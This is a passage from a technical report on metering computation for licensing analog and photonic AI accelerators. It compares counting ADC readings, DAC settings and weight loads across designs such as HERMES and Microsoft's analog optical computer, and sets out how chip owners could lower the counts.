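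That approach suits a rule about sales, because the score depends on what a chip could do and the buyer can't change the score afterwards. A usage meter has to account for software changing the precision from one job to the next.

Eight-bit ISAAC, for example, does 4 MACs per reading. If the owner switches to 4-bit inputs and 4-bit weights, each result needs only four input steps and two columns, so a reading covers 16 MACs. Under the export formula, each reading would represent 4 × 8 = 32 units of weighted work before the switch and 16 × 4 = 64 after it, so the owner would get twice as much per reading.

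Multiplying by the bit lengths of both numbers removes that advantage, because the value is 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 units before the switch and 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 after it. On a core that slices its numbers, each reading covers a fixed number of one-bit multiplications as long as the array is full and every slice uses all the bits its cell can hold. A plain count of readings is therefore a good measure of one-bit multiplications, though a poor measure of MACs.

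### Getting more work from each reading

An owner can lower the count in several ways without altering the chip. Most are ordinary energy-saving techniques, so a regulator could hardly forbid them.

A wire with 256 cells does 256 MACs per reading only if the model has 256 inputs to send to it. The first layer of the ResNet-9 network that IBM's researchers ran on HERMES has only 27 inputs, from a patch of three by three pixels in three colours. Sun and colleagues point to an even worse case, the "depthwise" layers in compact image-recognition networks, which process one channel at a time. With a three-by-three patch, each reading covers nine MACs however large the array is. An owner who replaced such layers with wide ones could do many times more work per reading, up to the limit set by the array's size.

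**Lowering precision.** Using fewer input steps and fewer columns per weight reduces the number of readings, as in the ISAAC example. RAELLA's software chooses the number of columns per weight, from two to eight, separately for each layer. It tries 108 ways of slicing the weights and picks the one with the fewest slices that keeps errors within a set limit, so an owner who tolerated more error would get a lower count.

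RAELLA reduces the number of ADC readings by first feeding an input in three large slices instead of eight small ones. If a resulting sum doesn't fit the ADC's range, the chip repeats that part of the input one bit at a time and reads only the columns that failed. About 98% of the first attempts succeed, and the number of readings falls by about 60%. Depending on the number of steps and columns, a full RAELLA array can do from 8 MACs per reading (eight steps and eight columns) to about 85 (three steps and two columns) on 8-bit numbers.

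Li and colleagues propose a different shortcut for their photonic design, HyAtten. A comparator picks out the signals that are too large for the 4-bit ADCs, and digital circuits redo those calculations. An ADC counter would miss up to 15% of the results, but a counter on the digital multipliers could record them.

A chip's owner could pack two results into one reading. Suppose a core multiplies one-bit inputs by one-bit weights and adds 15 products, so the sum is at most 15. The owner could store two weights in each cell, with the second multiplied by 16, so that the cell holds 0, 1, 16 or 17. The sum is then the first result plus 16 times the second, and digital circuits can separate the two. One 8-bit reading then gives the results of 30 MACs instead of 15.

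This trick needs an accurate core. To pack two such results into HERMES's 12-bit readings, each sum would have to fit in six bits, which limits it to 63 products. Each reading would then cover 126 MACs, fewer than the 256 the owner gets by using the whole wire. The cells would also have to distinguish 64 from 65, which is far beyond their three or four bits of accuracy. Packing would mainly help owners whose layers are too small to fill the array.

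### Charging every reading at the design maximum

The simplest defence is to count each reading as the most work the hardware allows, which on HERMES would be 256 MACs. An owner who fills the array then gets no more work than the licence has already counted, and one who chooses a slower or less efficient mode only wastes the allowance.

Owners whose models don't fill the cores pay for computation they don't get. The table shows the share of paid computation they would get on HERMES if all 256 ADCs in a core ran for every MVM, based on the sizes of the networks that Le Gallo and colleagues ran.

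| Work on HERMES | Weights used per core | Share of the charged MACs |
|---|---|---|
| Image-captioning network, average over 64 cores | 63,756 | 97% |
| Deep layer of ResNet-9 | 56,448 | 86% |
| Last layer of ResNet-9 | 2,240 | 3.4% |
| First layer of ResNet-9 | 1,512 | 2.3% |

In ResNet-9's first layer, the owner would pay for 43 times as many MACs as the model needs. That layer is also among the most heavily used, because the network repeats it for every position in the full-size image, while later layers work on smaller versions.

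Sparse models, in which many weights are zero, would also fare badly. Pruning can halve the number of MACs that a network such as ResNet-18 needs, according to results that Andrulis and colleagues cite for a design called FORMS. But if the remaining weights stay scattered around the array, the number of readings doesn't fall. Some people may find that acceptable, since export controls also rate chips on dense matrices, without credit for skipped zeros. However, counting conversions would discourage pruning, which saves energy.

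The unit also affects the maximum and how far it overstates the work a model does. RAELLA's cells and input circuits can each handle four bits at a time, so with 4-bit numbers a reading covers 512 MACs. If a regulator used 512 as the maximum, the owner of a typical 8-bit model, which performs 52 MACs per reading, would get only 10% of the licensed amount. If the licence counted one-bit multiplications instead, the maximum would be 512 × 4 × 4 = 8,192 per reading, and the 8-bit model would perform 52 × 8 × 8, or about 3,300, which is 40% of the maximum.

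Some designs have no obvious maximum number of MACs per ADC reading. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a core with only two modulators and a receiver that collects charge over time. The user can adjust how many inputs contribute to each output. Its test images are 112 by 112 pixels, so if one output took in a whole image before the ADC read it, a single reading would represent 12,544 MACs. The regulator would have to base the maximum on how long the receiver can collect charge before it overflows or noise swamps the signal. Assuming the maximum for every reading doesn't work at all for machines that repeat multiplications without converting the results in between.

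### Counting inputs instead of outputs

A meter could count the inputs to a core by recording each value that a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) sets. The work per DAC setting, in MACs, is the number of outputs that the input contributes to, divided by the number of input steps. A full HERMES core does 256 MACs per DAC setting, the same as per ADC conversion. The two rates are equal in any full, square array with one DAC per input and one ADC per column.

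ADC and DAC counts differ when the array is only partly full. Counting ADC conversions gives a lower usage figure per multiplication for layers with many inputs, and counting DAC conversions does the same for layers with many outputs.

| ResNet-9 layer on HERMES | Inputs | Outputs | MACs per ADC reading | MACs per DAC setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27 | 56 | 27 | 56 |
| Deep | 252 | 224 | 252 | 224 |
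| Last | 224 | 10 | 224 | 10 |

These figures assume that unused converters stay idle and aren't counted. If so, the meter could multiply the two counts for each MVM. In the first layer, 27 inputs times 56 outputs gives 1,512, the exact number of MACs. This would remove most of the overcounting for models that fit the array badly, and leaving part of the array empty would no longer distort the reading. The meter would have to take both counts during the same MVM, because multiplying totals from a whole day's work would give a meaningless number. It would also need a reliable signal of which converters were in use. An owner could still get more computation from each count through lower precision and packing.

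DAC counts alone are less reliable than ADC counts, mainly because tiles can share DAC outputs. In HyAtten, one shared DAC unit broadcasts the same input signals to 32 tiles, each with its own photonic array, so each DAC conversion can support up to 32 times as much work as it would in a single tile. An owner could get more work from each counted conversion by arranging calculations so that every tile could use the shared input. The ADC count would still rise with the work, because each tile needs its own readings.

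ADCs can also be shared, but this causes less trouble. Li and colleagues describe an earlier photonic design in which one ADC reads all 1,024 outputs of a 32 by 32 array in turn. The number of readings stays the same, and the meter has fewer places to monitor. But a regulator who estimated usage from the number of *converters* rather than *conversions* would be badly wrong.

Many DACs set weights rather than inputs. *A 128-Channel 0.2–8.2 V Calibrated DAC IC* explains that in photonic cores that don't share weights, the number of control voltages grows with the square of the core's width. A 128 by 128 core would need about 16,384 voltages for its weights and only 128 for its inputs. The weight voltages may stay constant for hours while the core works. A meter that counted conversions from all the DACs together would mostly measure how often the owner changed or adjusted the weights.

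Photonic cores built for attention feed in both matrices through fast modulators, so a DAC count includes two streams of numbers. The licence would have to specify whether it covers one or both.

Some newer designs have no electrical DAC to monitor. *The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes optical DACs, in which the modulator turns a digital number into a level of brightness. The modulator is divided into equal segments, and applying a voltage to a segment changes the light by one step. A 4-bit number needs 15 segments, and the value 4 switches on four of them. The wires to the segments carry ordinary digital signals, so a counter there could record each number sent. A counter that only detected changes in the signals would miss repeated numbers, because sending the same number twice leaves the wires unchanged, even though the core multiplies by it both times.

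HERMES presents a similar difficulty, since its inputs are timed pulses and a zero produces no pulse. Counting pulses would give sparse inputs a lower count, which could be fair to honest users. But an owner could then lower the count by recoding the inputs to contain more zeros. Counting the numbers loaded into the pulse circuits would avoid this.

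## Cores that do many multiplications between conversions

A count of conversions tracks the work only if a core converts each result soon after computing it. Designers have good reasons to delay conversion, since converters can use a lot of power and chip area. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) estimates that once noise is the limiting factor, each extra bit of resolution roughly quadruples an ADC's power use. Li and colleagues report that converters occupy more than half the chip in Lightening-Transformer, an earlier photonic design.

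Some cores do hundreds or thousands of multiplications for each conversion, so their owners get a low conversion count without cheating, by using them as designed.

### Microsoft's analog optical computer

In September 2025, Microsoft researchers described a machine that multiplies by the same matrix over and over and converts the result only at the end. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, built it from 16 tiny LEDs, 16 photodetectors for each sign of weight, and analog electronics that connect the detectors back to the LEDs. It handles 256 weights at a time. One pass around the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds:

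1. Each LED shines with a brightness that represents the current value of one variable.
2. Lenses spread each LED's light along one row of a light modulator, a panel of pixels that dims the light according to the stored weights. A second panel handles negative weights.
3. Each photodetector collects the light from one column, which adds up 16 products.
4. Analog circuits subtract the negative sums from the positive ones, add some other terms and drive the LEDs with the result.

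The loop carries out this equation, where **s**<sub>t</sub> is the list of 16 values after pass *t*:

**s**<sub>t+1</sub> = α(t) **s**<sub>t</sub> + β W f(**s**<sub>t</sub>) + γ (**s**<sub>t</sub> − **s**<sub>t−1</sub>) + **b**

W is the matrix of weights, and β scales its effect. The function f maps each value into a limited range. The α term keeps a share of the previous values, the γ term adds momentum in the direction the values are already moving, and **b** is a list of constants that describes the problem.

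The machine repeats this until the values stop changing, which is called reaching a fixed point. For example, if you start from 0 and repeatedly halve the number and add 1, you get 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. The loop runs without a clock or converters, and ADCs read the 16 voltages once the values have settled.

The machine does AI inference and optimisation. For inference, it runs equilibrium models, neural networks whose answer is the fixed point. These take about nine passes per input, or 180 nanoseconds. For optimisation, it looks for the best combination of settings, such as which financial transactions in a batch to settle. The researchers split one such problem, reconstructing a line of a medical image, into small pieces and solved them in 30 to 40 steps of 1,000 to 1,500 passes each.

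For inference, the machine waits 2.5 microseconds after the loop starts, then reads each variable 40 times over 6.4 microseconds (6.25 million readings a second per variable) to reduce noise.

Kalinin and colleagues don't state the work per conversion, but it can be calculated from their figures. Each variable receives 16 products per pass, so the MACs per reading equal 16 times the number of passes, divided by the number of readings. The optimisation rows below assume the same 40 readings.

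| Job | Passes | MACs per variable | Readings per variable | MACs per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 9 | 144 | 40 | 3.6 |
| Inference, read once | 9 | 144 | 1 | 144 |
| Optimisation | 1,000–1,500 | 16,000–24,000 | 40 | 400–600 |
| Optimisation, read once | 1,000–1,500 | 16,000–24,000 | 1 | 16,000–24,000 |

The optimisation figures apply to problems that use all 16 variables. The pieces of the medical image had only eight variables each, because the researchers used half of the machine's capacity to handle negative weights, so each reading for the image represents 200 to 300 MACs.

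The same unaltered machine can thus do 3.6 MACs per reading in one job and 24,000 in another. If a regulator counted every reading as 24,000 MACs, a user running inference in the published way would get 0.015% of the licensed computation. Even 24,000 is not a maximum, because the design doesn't limit how long the loop can run before a reading. The only natural limit is that further passes are useless once the values have settled.

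The loop also keeps running while the machine waits and reads. In those 8.9 microseconds it can complete 445 passes, though inference needs only nine. Counting all 445 gives 178 MACs per reading, so the licence would have to specify whether idle passes count as computation.

A digital computer did most of the arithmetic in the inference experiments. To recognise a handwritten digit, it first reduced 784 pixels to 16 numbers, which took 12,544 MACs. Nine optical passes then took 2,304 MACs, and the digital computer used another 160 to turn the 16 results into scores for the ten digits. If the digital steps ran on the licensed chip, an ordinary arithmetic counter would record 85% of the MACs.

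That balance would change in the large version that Kalinin and colleagues have planned. It would hold 100 million weights, which implies a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000, and make two billion passes a second. They expect it to run for tens to thousands of passes before each readout, at 200 million readings a second or fewer. Even if the ADCs read continuously at that top rate, each reading would cover ten passes and represent 100,000 MACs.

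### Adding up over time before reading

A less drastic way to save conversions is to accumulate several sums on a capacitor or detector and then read the total. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a memory array that receives its inputs one bit at a time. A 7-bit input would normally require seven readings per column.

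Their design adds two equal capacitors to each column. After each input bit, one capacitor holds the new sum and the other holds the running total. The circuit then connects them, the charge spreads evenly, and the new total is half the old total plus half the new sum. Each bit therefore counts half as much as the next, as binary requires when the smallest bit goes first. For an input of 3 (11 in binary) and a weight of 1, the total goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75, and multiplying by 4 gives 3.

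The column needs one reading at the end instead of seven. With 256 products on a wire and one cell per weight, each reading then covers 256 MACs instead of about 37. In simulations based on the circuit's layout, Yang and colleagues found that throughput rose 6.6-fold and that hardware errors lowered the accuracy of three test networks by no more than 0.4%.

The design takes one reading per result whether the input has one bit or seven, so it also loses the saving in readings that ordinary bit-by-bit cores get from less precise inputs.

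Photonic cores can accumulate for longer between conversions because light signals arrive quickly. *Toward Large-Scale Photonics-Empowered AI Systems* (2026) describes the TeMPO design, which collects photodetector current on a capacitor and so needs far fewer ADC readings, with a 60-fold reduction in the paper's example.

*All-optical temporal integration mediated by subwavelength heat antennas* (2025) describes a tiny device that adds up products as heat instead of charge. Pulses of light warm the device, which changes how it transmits light, and a separate beam reads the total. The experiment added up 1,000 products in 20 nanoseconds. The heat takes about 130 nanoseconds to leak away, which is projected to leave time for 6,500 products on one wavelength, or 260,000 if 40 wavelengths shared the device.

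Unlike Microsoft's loop, all these designs can do only a limited number of multiplications between conversions, because a capacitor fills up and heat leaks away. The number of inputs to a layer also limits how many products can be summed. The ResNet-9 layer that IBM's researchers split over eight HERMES cores has 2,016 inputs, less than 1% of the 260,000 projected for the heat device.

### Passing analog signals from one array to the next

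IBM's speech-recognition chip can skip the usual conversion between neural network layers. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes 34 arrays, or tiles, of phase-change memory that exchange pulses whose lengths represent numbers.

As on HERMES, the currents from the memory cells add on a wire, but here each wire charges a capacitor. The tile then sweeps a reference voltage steadily past the capacitor's voltage, and a comparator ends the output pulse when the two match, so the pulse length depends on the sum. The pulse can go straight into another tile as an input. A counter converts it to a number only if the chip sends it to an output block.

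The researchers ran two networks that use this ability very differently. The smaller one recognises 12 spoken keywords. Its three layers take 1,024 inputs to 512 values, then to another 512, then to 12 scores, for a total of 792,576 MACs. Only the 12 scores need converting, so the network performs 66,048 MACs per conversion. Converting after every layer would have taken 1,036 conversions, about 86 times as many, with 765 MACs per conversion. The chip got 86.14% of the keywords right, compared with 86.75% for the network in software.

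The chip also does each multiplication twice, once with the signs of the weight and the input reversed, to cancel errors in its circuits. If a licence were based on physical multiplications, the count would be 132,096 instead of 66,048.

The larger network, which transcribes speech, has 45 million weights spread over five chips. Its results leave the chips for digital processing after every matrix step. A wire adds up at most 2,048 products before conversion. A reading on the same chip can therefore represent 2,048 MACs or 66,048, depending on which network it runs.

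### Doing without ADCs

Some designs replace the ADC with a simpler circuit. *LIMO* (2025) uses sense amplifiers, which detect only whether a sum is positive or negative, and trains the network to tolerate the lost detail. It reports the same accuracy as software on image classification. *A Fully Hardware Implemented Accelerator Design in ReRAM Analog Computing without ADCs* (Dang, Li and Wang, 2024) removes the input converters as well, and uses random electrical noise to turn each result into a 0 or a 1.

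Like Lightelligence's PACE, these chips produce no ADC readings for a meter to count, but the meter could count their yes-or-no decisions if the licence defined a conversion broadly enough.

Mixed designs are harder to meter. *Fuse and Mix* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) presents a memory that compares an analog result with a few stored ranges and outputs the number of the matching range. This converts the result and applies the network's activation function, the simple non-linear operation between layers, in one step. In simulations of a photonic accelerator, the memory cut the energy for conversion and activation by about 65%.

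The memory can distinguish only a few ranges, so the design keeps ordinary ADCs for results that need more precision. Software chooses the path for each output channel. An owner could send most results through the memory, so a meter would have to count the memory's outputs as well as the ADCs' readings.

Other designs skip some conversions, depending on the data. *SimSkip* (2026) uses comparators to detect similar results so that the ADC can skip some of its work, and trains the network to account for the skipping. Two models with the same number of MACs could therefore produce different conversion counts, and an owner could train a model to keep its count low.

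### Approving a rate for each design

A regulator could examine each design before sale and set the number of MACs to count per reading. This would work well for the core from Yang and colleagues, where a full column always gives 256. It would work for TeMPO if the regulator assumed the longest accumulation the capacitor allows, though this would overcount MACs for owners who used shorter ones.

A meter for IBM's speech chip needs more than one rate for converting readings to MACs. A rate of 66,048 MACs per reading would give the owner of the speech-transcription network about 3% of the licensed computation, while a rate of 2,048 would give the owner of the keyword network 32 times the licensed amount.

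The meter could instead count the steps in which a tile adds up currents. Each tile has a local controller that issues digital signals for every such step, so the steps can be detected even when no conversion follows. But the user programs the controller, so the meter would have to monitor the signals that reach the tile rather than rely on what the program reports.

The equivalent for Microsoft's machine is loop time. An electronic switch closes the loop to start a run and opens it to reset the values. A digital timer could record how long the switch stays closed, divide by 20 nanoseconds and multiply by 256. The loop has no clock, so the timer would have to supply one.

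A 30-microsecond optimisation run would count as 1,500 passes, or 384,000 MACs, no matter how rarely the owner read the result. An 8.9-microsecond inference run would count as about 114,000 MACs, 49 times the 2,304 that the model needs. Most of that excess comes from the prototype's slow readout, which a better-engineered machine would shorten.

Billing by loop time would also overcharge users who leave part of the matrix empty. The machine can run an ordinary layered network by placing each layer's weights in a separate block of the matrix. A network with four equal layers would use 64 of the 256 weights, but its user would be billed for all of them.

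Alternatively, the regulator could approve the design only if its ADCs sample the whole time the loop is closed. At 6.25 million readings a second, eight passes occur between readings, so each reading would represent 128 MACs in every job. Owners could no longer read just once, so they would lose some of the energy savings that justify the design. However, the planned large version allows for ADCs that run all the time, and its designers estimate that they would use about one watt out of 800.

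Any approved rate would need regular revision. A shorter path around the loop would fit more passes into each microsecond, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Experimental Computer Could Run AI Workloads With Less Energy* reports that the team expects to build a new generation every two years.

### What limits the trend

Once a result has been converted to a number, it can travel through the rest of the chip without picking up more noise, whereas an analog result carries its errors into the next multiplication. *A Time-Encoded Analog Photonic Interposer for Energy-Efficient Integration of Analog Vision Sensors* (2026), which uses light to send analog signals from a camera sensor to an analog accelerator, puts the noise from the sensor and the link at about 14% and assumes 0.6% for the layers after that.

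Training can compensate for some of this. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) found that distortions in its analog network grew worse with depth, but including a model of the hardware in training restored accuracy to the ideal level. This works for distortions that a designer can predict, but random noise is harder to train away. As researchers moved more layers of IBM's speech network onto the chips, accuracy fell faster than the layers' separate losses would suggest.

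Microsoft's loop handles noise better than a chain of layers does, because each pass pulls the values back towards the fixed point. The prototype's signal is only about 10 to 30 times as strong as its noise, but its digit classifications still matched those of its simulation for 99.8% of the images. Tasks that need a precise number were more sensitive to noise. To draw smooth curves, the researchers had to run each input up to 11 times and average the results, which also multiplies the number of readings by up to 11.

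The fixed-point method suits only certain models. One of *Nature*'s referees wrote in the *Peer Review File* that the machine excels at a specific task but does not represent a new paradigm. Another pointed out that equilibrium networks have attracted interest for years without coming into practical use. The published results don't settle how useful the method is. On handwritten digits, the machine scored 95.0% with 256 weights, and an ordinary single-pass network of the same size scored 94.4%. The machine did nine times as many multiplications to gain 0.6 percentage points, although the researchers consider the task too easy to show what repeated passes can do.

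This also affects what a licence should charge for. If the licence is meant to limit how capable a model can be, it should perhaps charge less for nine passes through the same weights than for nine layers with different weights.

Counting conversions is somewhat more reliable for today's language models because they use attention, which Ambrogio and colleagues state requires digitisation. They state that networks that store intermediate results require it too. Recent plans for analog hardware still assume digitisation. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) describes a chip that converts signals before and after each matrix multiplication, for models that activate only some of their parts for each input. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) describes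 tiles that end in ADCs, with digital processors nearby.

That protection would weaken if language models came to rely on repeated passes through the same weights. Kalinin and colleagues argue that such models would suit their machine, and cite recent examples with billions of parameters that run on digital chips.

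## Counting weight-loading events

Even a core that makes thousands of passes through the same weights between conversions must load them at least once. In most designs, digital circuits control the loading, so a counter can record it even if the core rarely produces a reading. The amount of computation per load depends on how long the weights stay in place.

### How HERMES writes a weight

HERMES stores each weight in four phase-change devices. A short, strong pulse of current melts a spot of the material, which cools into a state that conducts poorly. A gentler pulse heats the spot until part of it crystallises and conducts better. The result of any one pulse is unpredictable, so the chip writes, checks and writes again. Le Gallo and colleagues describe the sequence:

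1. A small digital controller in each core selects one diagonal of the 256 by 256 array. The diagonal has one cell in each row and each column, so no wire carries the programming current of more than one cell.
2. The core has 32 programming DACs, which each serve eight columns in turn. Covering a diagonal takes eight turns for each of the four devices in a cell.
3. The DACs reset all four devices with a pulse of 125 nanoseconds and 700 microamps. They then set one or both of the devices that match the weight's sign, with a pulse of 250 nanoseconds and 125 microamps.
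4. The controller fine-tunes one device. After each pulse the ADCs read the cell, and the distance from the target determines the current of the next pulse.
5. Fine-tuning ends when the reading is within five ADC counts of the target (the largest weights read 80 or 160, depending on the method) or after 30 rounds.

Just resetting a core takes 256 × 4 × 8 = 8,192 turns of the DACs. If every diagonal needed all 30 rounds, fine-tuning would take at least 14 milliseconds, enough time for about 26,000 multiplications in four-phase mode.

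The controller's commands are ordinary digital signals, so a meter could count pulses, diagonals or whole cores. Pulses are a poor unit because their number depends on how precisely the weights are written. In *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*, Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025) programmed 32 cells of resistive memory (ReRAM), which stores a weight as the resistance of a thin oxide layer. Each cell needed about 11 pulses to land within 2% of its target and about 89 to land within 0.2%, so a pulse counter would record about eight times as much use for the same weights. Counting the diagonals selected for each new load, and treating all the rounds of checking as part of that load, avoids this.

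### Other ways to set weights

Many analog cores use SRAM, the fast memory in a processor's cache. A chip writes SRAM row by row in ordinary memory cycles, with no pulses or checks, and SRAM loses its contents when the power goes off. The cells are also large, and Le Gallo and colleagues judge that existing SRAM designs can't hold more than about 10 megabytes of weights in a reasonable area. These chips therefore keep the model in outside memory and load part of it at a time.

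Reloading SRAM takes little enough time and energy to do constantly. *IMAGINE* (2024), which describes an SRAM chip for image recognition, estimates that fetching weights over a 32-bit link would take nearly as many cycles as processing one image and add less than 10% to the energy. In some designs in *AccelCIM* (2026), an array can multiply with one row of weights while it rewrites another. A meter that inferred loading from pauses in the computation would miss those writes, so a meter should monitor the write signal directly.

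Photonic cores vary more. *Photonic-Electronic Integrated Circuits for High-Performance Computing and AI Accelerators* (Ning, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares tiny heaters, phase-change materials and fast electrical modulators as ways to set a weight. The table lists them beside the two electronic memories.

| Core | What a digital counter can see | How fast weights can change | How long they last |
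|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change memory (HERMES) | Diagonal selections and pulse commands | Milliseconds per core | Without power, but they drift |
| SRAM | Row writes | One memory cycle per row | Until the power goes off |
| Photonic, heaters | New values sent to the heaters' DACs | Up to a few hundred thousand times a second | While the heaters have power |
| Photonic, phase-change | Pulse commands | About 10,000 times a second | Without power |
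| Photonic, fast modulators | A DAC conversion for every weight | Billions of times a second | One time step, if the weights stream |

Photonic weights also need adjusting when the model stays the same, because no two manufactured chips are identical. These adjustments go through the same DACs as a new model, so a simple counter would record both. In one design Zhu and colleagues describe, a capacitor beside each modulator holds the modulator's voltage so that many modulators can share a DAC. Capacitors leak, so such a core would presumably have to rewrite the same weights at intervals, and its count would rise even when the core was idle.

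Cores that take both matrices as fast signals, such as Opticore's, have no separate loading step to count. Every weight arrives through a converter, so a weight-loading meter would just count conversions.

### When the model stays on the chip

The largest network that Le Gallo and colleagues ran writes captions for images and spreads 4.08 million weights over all 64 cores. A caption takes up to 24 steps, or about 98 million MACs if each step uses every weight once. Loading the network and writing one such caption yields 1.5 million MACs per core load. After a million captions the figure is 1.5 trillion, and the meter still reads 64 core loads. At 1.43 microseconds a step, the million captions would take about half a minute, excluding off-chip data transfers.

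Assuming a fixed amount of work per load can't fix this, because the design doesn't limit how much work the chip can do per load. *MXFormer* (2026) proposes an accelerator for language and image models that stores the entire model on the chip to avoid moving weights. A load counter on it would record almost nothing after the first day.

The count of weight loads shows how often the owner changes models. A regulator could use it to limit how many different models a chip runs, or to require a licence for each new one. It would work poorly for pausing a chip, though, because if the regulator stopped issuing licences, the owner couldn't load a new model but the chip would go on running the old one.

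### When the model doesn't fit

A chip that is too small for its model loads one part, multiplies, saves the results and loads the next part. The count then rises with use:

**Array loads = array-sized blocks in the model × batches processed**

A batch is a group of inputs that the chip processes before changing its weights. *COMPASS* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) simulated batch processing on chips that hold 1.125, 2 and 4.5 megabytes of weights. These capacities imply that each 256 by 256 array holds 16,384 four-bit weights, or 8 kilobytes. The table gives the minimum number of array loads per image for two image-recognition networks.

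| Images per batch | ResNet18 (5.57 MB) | VGG16 (65.97 MB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 713 | 8,445 |
| 4 | 178 | 2,111 |
| 16 | 45 | 528 |
| 256 | 2.8 | 33 |

A licence for a million array loads would let ResNet18 process about 1,400 images in batches of one or about 359,000 in batches of 256.

The number of MACs per load also depends on the type of layer. In a fully connected layer, each weight does one MAC per input, so a full array does 16,384 MACs per load for each input in the batch. A convolution layer reuses its weights at every position in an image, so with a 32-by-32-pixel image it can do 1,024 times as many MACs for the same load. Park and colleagues' software also copies some layers into several arrays so that slow layers keep up with fast ones, and every copy adds to the load count without adding MACs.

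### Getting more work from each load

Large batches are the easiest way to lower the number of weight loads, and they also make the chip faster and more efficient. But each input has to wait for the rest of its batch, so Park and colleagues recommend fairly small batches. The delay would be noticeable in a chat with a language model, but not when processing a million stored documents overnight.

On-chip memory also limits batch size, since the chip has to keep intermediate results for every input. *MXFormer* calculates the effect on Nvidia's A100, a digital chip, running BERT-Base, a small language model. At a batch of one, the A100 transfers 140 times as many additional bytes per input as a chip that stores the whole model. At a batch of 150, the most that fits in the memory set aside, it transfers 1.93 times as many.

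Batching doesn't reduce the number of writes per input for attention, because both of the matrices it multiplies change with each input. *Hamun* (Sabri, Riera and González, 2025) simulates a ReRAM accelerator that rewrites its arrays during every inference. The accelerator has to write the attention matrices again for each input in a batch, while the ordinary layers share their weights across the batch.

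Sabri and colleagues point out that either matrix can serve as the weights while the other supplies the inputs, so an owner can also choose which one to write. Zhu and colleagues give an example where four query vectors of 512 numbers multiply a key matrix of 512 by 1,024, which takes about 2.1 million MACs. Storing the keys means writing 524,288 numbers, or four MACs for each number written. Storing the queries means writing 2,048 numbers, or 1,024 MACs for each. An owner can do the same with an ordinary layer by writing the inputs into the array and streaming the trained weights through the input side. At these sizes, the swap needs 256 times as many input conversions and far more steps, so it suits an SRAM core with time to spare, and a DAC counter would show the extra conversions.

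Owners with many chips can avoid reloading weights. VGG16 needs about 15 times the capacity of Park and colleagues' largest chip, so 15 of those chips could hold it if the pieces packed well, and each chip would load its share only once. ResNet18 is only slightly too big for one chip, so the owner could leave 4.25 MB of weights in place and load the other 1.32 MB in turn into the remaining space. That would cut the weights written per batch to less than a quarter.

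Model designers have found other ways to rewrite fewer weights, for reasons unrelated to metering. *CIMPool* (2025) describes a system that builds its weights from a pool that stays fixed during a run, plus small corrections. Only the corrections need rewriting, and their array can be up to eight times smaller than the pool's. Sabri and colleagues also discuss an earlier method, ARAS, that makes successive layers' weights more alike so that fewer cells need to change.

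All these techniques reduce wear on the hardware as well as lowering the count. ReRAM cells typically wear out after a million to a billion writes, though *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* reports more than a trillion for advanced devices. Sabri and colleagues estimate that their accelerator would last about a year at 25% use, even after improvements that extended its life 13-fold. They track wear with counters kept on the host computer to save chip area. A licence meter would need its counters on the chip, because the owner controls the host.

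### Write counts as a sign of training

Training, unlike inference, changes a model's weights, so a steady stream of weight writes might indicate that an owner is training a model. Many regulators want to know this most.

Counting weight-loading events looks promising for methods that train inside an analog array. The core multiplies forwards to get a result and backwards to trace the error, then changes each weight in proportion to its input times its error. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) explains how to make that change without calculating it digitally. The chip sends random trains of pulses along the rows and columns, with more pulses for larger inputs and errors. A cell changes when pulses on its row and column coincide, so on average it moves by the right amount. *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing* (2024)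 gives the number of pulses per cell as the desired change divided by the smallest step the device can make. For example, a change of 0.01 on a device with steps of 0.002 takes five pulses.

When used after every training example, this method produces a continuous stream of write pulses mixed in with the multiplications. The pulses are also "open-loop", meaning the chip doesn't check the result after each one. Falcone and colleagues measured how the same 32 cells respond to checked pulses, which suit loading a finished model, and to open-loop pulses, which suit training. They then used those measurements to simulate training whole networks. A digital controller would be able to distinguish the two kinds of pulse as it sent them.

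But training doesn't have to produce many writes. Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues (*Mixed-precision deep learning based on computational memory*, 2020) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits on 397,520 phase-change devices. A digital unit added up the small changes to each weight and sent a pulse only when the total was as large as one step of the device. This cut the number of updates more than a thousandfold compared with changing every weight after every image. The network reached 97.73% accuracy, compared with 98.30% for ordinary software training.

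In a more efficient version of the design, they calculated that the chip would program one device for every two training images. Over the experiment's 1.8 million images (60,000 images, 30 times each), that comes to 900,000 pulses, or 2.3 per device, plus occasional refreshes of devices that had reached their limit. Loading a finished model into the same number of devices at Falcone and colleagues' 11 pulses per cell would take 4.4 million pulses. The two figures come from different kinds of memory, but they suggest that a whole training run can need fewer write pulses than a single careful load.

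Calibration can produce a high pulse count without any training. Analog training methods need to know each device's symmetric point, the value at which a pulse up and a pulse down cancel out. According to *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (2026), engineers usually find it by alternating the two until the weight settles, and devices with finer steps need more pulses. Falcone and colleagues used 500 pulses per device. At that rate, calibration alone would send each device over 200 times as many pulses as Nandakumar and colleagues' training run did.

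Sparse writes reduce device wear and can make training more efficient. If each of the 1.8 million images had sent a pulse to every device, each device would have received more pulses than the weakest ReRAM cells can survive, assuming a small training pulse does as much damage as a full write. *Analog Alchemy* (2024), a thesis that simulated training on phase-change memory, compared four ways to update weights and found that training was efficient only when changes were accumulated before being written. Photonic phase-change weights face tighter limits, since the device that Ning and colleagues cite had been shown to switch just over 1,600 times.

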